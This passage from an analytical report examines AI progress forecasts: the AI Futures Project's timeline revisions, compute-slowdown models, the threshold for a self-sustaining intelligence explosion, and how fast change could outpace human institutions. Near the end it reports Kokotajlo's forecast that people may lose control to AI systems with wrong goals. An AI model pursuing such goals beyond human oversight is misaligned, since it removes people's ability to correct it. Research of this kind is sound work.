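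These grades mostly test the scenario's account of ordinary progress, because in *AI 2027* AI doesn't make software research 1.9 times as fast until the end of 2026, and the dramatic events come in 2027. Even if the scenario is nearly right about its first year, it could be completely wrong about what happens once the feedback loop starts.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The group's members moved their own forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier at each update in 2026. Until August they mainly forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

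| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He reduced this to one year after seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, though no measurement required the change.

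In August the group added a method that avoids the question of which time horizon is long enough. It starts from AI's uplift to programmers and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This points to spring 2028. The group's reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Staff may have exaggerated the uplift, but the doubling time would still hold if they did so by the same proportion each time. Kokotajlo got similar dates from revenue and time horizons, though the three methods are only partly independent because the same person chose the inputs for all of them.

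The largest revision came on 10 November, less than two weeks after METR finished its investigation at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Everyone in the group now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

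A miss at the 4% level would normally be strong evidence against a model, but here the observation is uncertain. With the lower speed-up that METR measured for all developers, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3, and the result would be much less surprising.

The group based its forecast on more than the feedback loop. One calculation extends recent growth in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and assumes that progress does not speed up. It still gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. However, the recent pace already includes help from AI, so this calculation shows what could happen if the loop stopped getting stronger. Progress would be slower without the loop. Another calculation, based on how much staff say AI speeds up their own work, gives mid-2028.

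### Which forecasts people ask for and remember

Forecasters can be graded only on the questions they were asked, and most questions about AI concern the benchmarks that developers work hardest on. Steinhardt's robustness test received less of that effort, and it was the one where progress was slower than forecast. If the 2022 tournament had asked about tasks that need judgement or physical skill, AI might have surprised its participants less.

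The wording of a question also affects which errors can be seen so far. When researchers name 2054 as the likely date for an achievement, an earlier arrival would show that they were too pessimistic, but nobody can show that they were too optimistic until 2054 has passed. The same applies to the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI. Nearly all the misses recorded so far for forecasts of this type are therefore bound to be cases where AI arrived early.

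By contrast, predictions with near deadlines have mostly overestimated AI progress. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were premature, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Famous people made most of these failed predictions, which give AI its reputation for hype.

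The two records are compatible because they cover different forecasters. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

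*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such tournaments would soon reveal both overestimates and underestimates of progress, but it would remain unclear how much weight to give a forecaster's record on next year's benchmarks for questions about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

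## Models of slower compute and of the feedback loop

Forecasters who extend a trend assume its causes will continue as before. A formal model specifies the causes, so forecasters can change one and recalculate. The models in this debate use similar equations, and their answers differ mainly because they use different values for how much algorithmic progress depends on compute and how much each improvement in AI speeds up research on the next.

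### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled a world with no explosive loop. They assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). On a logarithmic scale the growth rates add up:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

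Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. They also assume that researchers improve A by running experiments, which take an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which requires:

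growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

If a laboratory splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate, g, and the result is:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ / β) × g

Time-horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, as long as ε, λ and β stay constant.

Suppose compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the new rate is ln 2.5 / ln 5, or 57% of the old one. If horizon growth slows in proportion, a doubling time of four months becomes 4 / 0.57, or about seven months. After three years, horizons have grown 35-fold instead of 512-fold.

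To check that ε is constant, the team compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within families, and 95% after they corrected for how developers divided compute between model size and data. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

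#### The seven-year delay

The team based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more doublings remain when the slowdown begins. Each remaining doubling adds the difference between the slow and fast doubling times to the delay. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about two doublings behind its 50% horizon, so if the doubling time rose from four months to seven, the 80% milestone would be delayed six months more than the 50% milestone.

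The seven-year figure is out of date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in the spring of 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings longer. With a doubling every four months, a model would reach that horizon around the spring of 2028. If compute growth had dropped to 2.5× immediately, then under the rule, it would get there in the autumn of 2029, about a year and a half later. Models are closer to a one-month horizon than they were in 2025, and this slowdown is milder than the one in the original forecast.

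When the model allows ε to fall as compute grows, it fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and predicts longer delays. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then comes seven years late instead of two.

#### Do algorithms follow compute?

The comparison within model families tests only how horizons respond to training compute when methods stay the same. It does not test the more questionable assumption that methods improve in step with experiment compute. The historical trends do not test it either, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one affects the other. OpenAI's staff, for example, also grew exponentially, at about 1.6× a year.

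Whitfill and colleagues tried adding staff to the model. Using estimates of the relative importance of staff and compute at OpenAI, they found that halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The rows below apply the same parameters to the worked case, alongside two of the earlier assumptions about algorithms. In every row, the doubling time starts at four months with compute growing 5× a year.

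| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute grows 2.5× a year | Doubling time if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A steady 3× a year, whatever happens to compute | 5.4 months | 10 months |
| 3× a year at first, half of it dependent on larger training runs | 6.1 months | 20 months |
| Experiment compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6× a year | 6.4 months | 32 months |
| Experiment compute alone | 7.0 months | Growth fades out |

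The choice among the four assumptions matters little if compute growth only slows, since all four put the new doubling time between five and seven months, but it matters greatly if compute growth stops completely.

The speed-up of 2024 is a harder test, because horizons grew faster while the leading models' training compute grew more slowly than usual. Total spending on experiments may have grown faster, but reasoning training also changed how much capability developers got from a given amount of compute. A rule fitted to 2018–2025 averages over that change and would not predict another like it. The rule is best read as an estimate of the delay that slower compute growth would cause if nothing else changed.

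### Forecasts built on compute

Forecasters used compute to predict advanced AI well before anyone measured time horizons. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several biological anchors. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, which gives a low estimate, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹, which gives a very high one. For other anchors, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need.

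Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford such a training run. The median was about 2050. AI does no research in this model, so the forecast includes no feedback loop.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Halving it every two years makes training 32 times as efficient over a decade, while the threefold yearly gain that researchers have since estimated makes it about 59,000 times as efficient. Ordinary progress could therefore be much faster than the forecast assumed, even if its estimate of the compute required was right.

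Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the feedback loop. As AI automates more tasks in Davidson's model, it contributes more labour to research and more output to the economy, which pays for more chips. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The central assumption was that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute.

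By a rough calculation that leaves out AI's help, effective compute would rise by four orders of magnitude in 3.4 years if it grew 15-fold a year, and in 4.6 years if it grew 7.5-fold. These growth rates are more recent than Davidson's, so the difference between three years and 3.4 does not measure the feedback loop's contribution. But if the gap is four orders of magnitude, ordinary growth in inputs could close it within a few years.

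The AI Futures Project's model represents the research process in more detail. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much the company learns from each. The results raise effective compute again, and the model allows for ideas getting harder to find.

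The group's November calculation comes closest to a run without the loop. It reached a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 with no further speed-up from AI, but its pace already included a 1.7-fold boost from AI. Without that boost, the remaining 14 months or so would become about 24, and the date would move to the autumn of 2028. This is only simple division, but it suggests that the loop brings the forecast date forward by less than a year, as long as the forecast's other assumptions hold.

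### The condition for an explosion

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E in the research equation gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with no new chips or people. If λ is smaller, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and progress slows. The ratio r = λ / β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of effort. In this simple case, an explosion requires r to exceed 1.

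Cunningham and colleagues extended the condition to research that AI only partly automates. The strength of the loop, written here as s, is the product of three quantities:

s = r × (rise in research effort from better AI) × (rise in AI capability from better algorithms)

All three are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If s is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with people, chips and every other outside input held fixed.

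#### What a weak loop does

A loop with s below 1 also speeds up progress. An initial gain in efficiency produces a second gain s times as large, which produces a third s² times as large, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − s) times the initial gain. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, the pace of progress eventually settles at 1 / (1 − s) times what it would be without the loop. Progress is 1.25 times as fast when s is 0.2, twice as fast when s is 0.5, and ten times as fast when s is 0.9.

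With a weak loop, progress still depends on outside inputs. If growth in all of them halves, the pace halves too, whatever the value of s. But the loop can hide a slowdown. In the worked case, slower compute growth cut the pace to 57% of its old level. A new loop with a strength of 0.43 would restore the old pace, so an observer who looked only at time horizons would see no change.

A weak feedback loop and a strong one can produce the same observed speed-up. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by October 2026. That would fit a loop with a strength of about 0.4 that has had its full effect, or a stronger loop that has barely begun to take effect.

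*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It equals the gain in research productivity from better AI, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be very fast below the threshold, and a system can cross the threshold with no visible change in pace.

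The number can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose that each unit of gain at either of two laboratories produces a further gain of 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but the number for the two together is 1.1.

### How strong the loop is now

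Cunningham and colleagues estimated the threshold from public data. They put both algorithmic progress and growth in research effort at threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. For s to exceed 1, each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

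For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort roughly tenfold. If AI's uplift was negligible when 3.7 Sonnet was released and fourfold by the release of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point increased the uplift by about 9%, and the loop has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift from coding agents gives about 6% a point, or 0.4 of the required strength.

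This is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the latest point. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the last four added about 19%, which is above the threshold. But total research effort rises by less than uplift, because it also needs experiment compute.

The result is just as sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, since r depends on it. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

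| Algorithmic progress a year | Returns to research (r) | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress across all of training, tenfold a year, which already puts the loop above the threshold. That guess is hard to reconcile with the ECI. If training compute also grew fivefold a year, the formula would give a rise of about 25 points a year, but the best score rose by about 15. Threefold algorithmic progress would give about 18. The tenfold figure would fit only if the leading models' training compute had hardly grown.

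Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If so much extra effort brings only a modest increase in progress, r is lower than these estimates suggest.

In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

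#### Is the loop 5–10 times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply 0.6, although Naam drew on their model. In their formula, with r equal to 1, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that AI raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points.

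Such a low figure is plausible if staff greatly exaggerate AI's help or if faster coding does little for research as a whole. It is harder to reconcile with METR's October assessment. A loop with a strength of 0.2 should eventually make progress 1.25 times as fast, while METR's estimates imply that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The estimate for all developers implies a factor of about 1.3, which is much closer to Naam's range. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but without a sudden explosion.

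The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 by comparing AI progress with spending on research. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more than the last. Their model of the feedback loop suggested that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

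On the ECI, each extra point takes about 17% more effective compute. The amount required therefore rises exponentially in every model discussed here, including those that explode, so the rise does not show which side of the threshold AI is on. That depends on whether better AI reduces the resources needed for research faster than each new point increases them. Harder ideas make an explosion less likely by making β larger, but they rule it out only if β is large enough to outweigh the growth in AI's contribution.

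### Whether compute would hold research back

These estimates concern AI as an assistant. If AI could do the work of every researcher, the loop's strength would depend on whether unlimited researchers could make much progress with a limited supply of chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress.

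In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the condition for a software-only explosion in each case. If compute and labour are substitutes, λ must exceed β, as before. In the borderline case where σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of research must exceed β. If compute and labour are complements, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Human researchers could then also produce an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

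They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one laboratory in one year. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour appeared to be close substitutes.

The other version of their model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. In this version, the estimate for σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

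Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are too poor to decide. They had no separate record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of possible frontier-scale experiments, which is the input the second version is meant to study. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that the assumed proportion was itself far off. The first estimate depends less on this assumption but ignores the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

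#### How fast could research go on fixed chips?

Davidson tackled the same problem by working out the maximum speed that each degree of substitution allows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula for the pace of research:

pace = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is cognitive labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ equals (σ − 1) / σ. When ρ is negative, compute and labour are complements. In that case, if compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

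| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. On that basis, even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson considers a limit below tenfold implausible. With abundant labour, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of its software. Most of these options have no close equivalent in a factory.

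Davidson also doubts that the factory estimates apply. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments at any given level of capability. Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

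Ryan Greenblatt has objected to the formula itself, which treats compute and labour symmetrically. A low ρ therefore also implies that extra compute soon stops helping if the number of researchers stays the same. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labour behind frontier research grew by three or four. With a ρ of −0.4, a ten-thousandfold rise in compute relative to labour would have cut the value of a company's compute, relative to that of its staff, about 40-fold. Laboratories should then have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share has grown.

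Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula with a low ρ. The objection is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less than raw compute. Greenblatt also asks us to imagine a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. This company would probably make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can reply that researchers already say they are short of it, which suggests that the limit is not far above their present speed.

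Greenblatt's argument makes a very low ceiling less likely but does not rule one out at a higher level. Present uplift cannot resolve the question either, because with ten times the labour, the pace varies only from 2.4 to 3.2 for values of ρ between −0.4 and 0, a smaller range than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the speed-up. The differences become large only at levels of automation that no laboratory has reached.

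### Limits on a strong loop

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that stage needed no compute, the gain would be only twofold. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other stage.

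Good ideas within an approach can also run out. In Burtsev's version, progress becomes steadily harder as AI nears the approach's limit, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart the process.

Time is another constraint, because improvements take effect only after a company has trained, tested and deployed the next model. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Capability would then become infinite after 6 / (1 − 0.8), or 30 months, but the doublings just before that date would have to take almost no time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time for each trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could instead keep getting faster without becoming infinite at a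 finite date, as with e^(t²).

If the development cycle has a fixed length and the reproduction number is 1.5, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle. With four-month cycles, that limits growth to about 3.4-fold a year, however many researchers and chips the company has.

None of these limits is necessarily low. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also considers loops in which AI improves chip designs and builds more chip factories. These loops would start more gradually than a software loop but might eventually raise effective compute by 20–30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary progress, at 15-fold growth a year, would take 17–26 years to produce the same increase, if it could continue that long. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds.

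The table below compares the models' predictions. "No loop" means that AI contributes nothing to research, "weak" means a strength below 1, and "strong" means a strength above 1.

| Model | No loop | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Horizon growth proportional to compute growth | Not modelled | Excluded by assumption |
| Biological anchors | Transformative AI around 2050 | Not modelled | Not modelled |
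| Compute-centric model | About 3.4 years from 20% to 100% of tasks, at 15-fold growth | A shorter transition | Could take less than a year |
| AI Futures Model | Superhuman AI researcher around autumn 2028, by rough division | The same milestone by the end of 2027 at the current pace | Earlier, with rapid acceleration afterwards |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pace set by outside inputs | 1 / (1 − s) times as fast, then steady | Acceleration until a bottleneck weakens the loop |
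| Whitfill and Wu | Progress depends on people and compute | Fixed compute makes progress slow down | Software-only explosion, very unlikely if compute and labour are complements |
| Burtsev | Progress can still be fast | Each gain leads to smaller ones | Gains compound, at a speed limited by the development cycle |

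## Whether rapid progress matters without a feedback loop

The feedback loop brings forward the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by less than a year, according to a rough calculation from the AI Futures Project's forecast. If ordinary progress reaches the same abilities only a little later, the loop may matter less than the debate about it implies. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that people tend to combine: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone can reject the belief about self-improvement and still expect superintelligence, or expect superintelligence soon but doubt that it will change daily life quickly.

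### The case that ordinary progress is enough

In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote a preface to Naam's essay on the intelligence explosion. Smith was undecided about whether an explosion was coming and unsure that the answer mattered much in practice, because AI was already superhuman in many respects and "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion in 2027. By November, Smith thought almost every conversation about AI safety in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it, and increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion.

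The prediction for 2040 is plausible even on pessimistic assumptions about inputs. If spending on chips stays flat, so that training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, and half of algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, effective compute still grows about threefold a year. That is more than a millionfold by 2040. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text. Even slow growth in inputs would therefore allow another advance of that size, starting from models that can already solve famous mathematical problems.

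In 2018, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models from human feedback, said he expected a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows 2.8% a year and doubles about every 25 years, whereas the slow phase would mean growth of 19% a year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's reasoning is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine today could probably have built a slightly less remarkable one a little earlier, and people would have found that useful too. A slow takeoff gives more warning than an abrupt one, but most institutions would still find it extremely fast.

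### How research effort could grow on existing trends

MacAskill and Moorhouse tried to estimate how continued trends would affect science and technology as a whole. They measured "AI research effort" by the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems in use.

They start with training. Compute for the largest runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, so effective training compute was growing more than tenfold. Models of a fixed ability were also becoming cheaper to run. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. Meanwhile the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used all these gains to run more copies of models with the same ability,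 the number of copies would grow by:

10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. Growing 25-fold in a year is a 2,400% increase, 600 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate, because developers can also make models smarter, and better training after the text-prediction stage might add another factor of three.

Some of the tenfold gain is doubtful, though. Falling prices partly reflect cheaper chips, which the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes. Removing a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip prices reduces the total from 25-fold to about 19-fold. The paper also notes that halving a model's running cost by shrinking it takes about four times as much effective training compute. On that basis, a tenfold gain in training would cut running costs only by a factor of 3.2, and the number of copies would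 grow eightfold a year. That is still about 170 times as fast as growth in human researchers, so the conclusion would hold even with a large error in the inputs.

#### From research effort to technology

AI research effort can grow this fast today without much effect, because it starts from a low level. The effect becomes large when AI's contribution to research equals that of all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity and expect within two decades, perhaps much sooner. They model technology with an equation like those used for AI research:

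growth rate of A ∝ S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here A is the level of technology and S is total research effort. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and 2.4 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort would have to rise 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year. Over ten years the total increase is:

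21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

Doubling research effort every year would have about the same effect and would produce roughly a century of progress in a decade.

In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity just as training runs stop growing, and no feedback loop follows. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in a decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280. But the experiments on algorithms suggest that efficiency might improve much more slowly if training runs stopped growing. The table applies the same equation to slower rates:

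| Yearly gain from algorithms after parity | Growth in AI research effort | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (the conservative scenario) | 5× a year | About 280 |
| 1.7× (half the gain depends on larger runs) | 3.4× a year | About 190 |
| 1.1× (88% depends on larger runs) | 2.2× a year | About 100 |
| None | 2× a year | About 80 |

In the last row, only the supply of chips grows, yet technology advances about eight times as fast as usual. The result depends much more on AI reaching parity than on AI improving afterwards.

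Physical experiments are a harder problem for the calculation. Drug trials take time no matter how clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow fields. A larger research workforce could also design better experiments and learn more from existing data.

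A footnote to the paper gives a less favourable model, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. The pace of progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort over ten years would steadily raise the pace to about 13 times today's. The average would be about seven times today's pace, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress. If effort only doubled each year, the decade would bring about 36 years of progress. Both figures ignore ideas getting harder to find, so they are too high for this model. Even so, several decades of progress in one decade would be an enormous change.

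The scenario is also a little artificial, because AI that can do the work of biologists and engineers can presumably do AI research too. A feedback loop might still not develop if AI research ran into steep diminishing returns or a shortage of chips, or if governments forbade companies to automate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at about even, close to the 49% of simulations in which Tadepalli finds one. Their calculation shows that rapid technological change does not require such a loop, but it may still require AI good enough to automate its own development.

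### What a strong loop would change

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027 and expects progress to accelerate greatly afterwards. Unless AI companies slow down substantially, he expects people to lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals within a couple of years.

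Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a loop running on a fixed pool of chips will produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil named this question as the main disagreement with Christiano, who by then was also arguing that superintelligence could come soon. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. This view dates from the autumn; earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel now expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as was made in the six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

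A sixfold speed-up would leave much less time to correct mistakes. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover a serious fault in a model, understand it and fix it in a successor. At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, the best models gain seven or eight points in six months. At six times that pace they would gain 45, almost the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The successor would be so different that the fix might no longer work.

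MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Human institutions don't speed up with technology. America's drug regulator, for example, has to give at least 15 days' notice before its advisers meet. But any fast technological change creates this pressure, including the kind in the table above. A feedback loop would make it arrive sooner and give people less practice beforehand.

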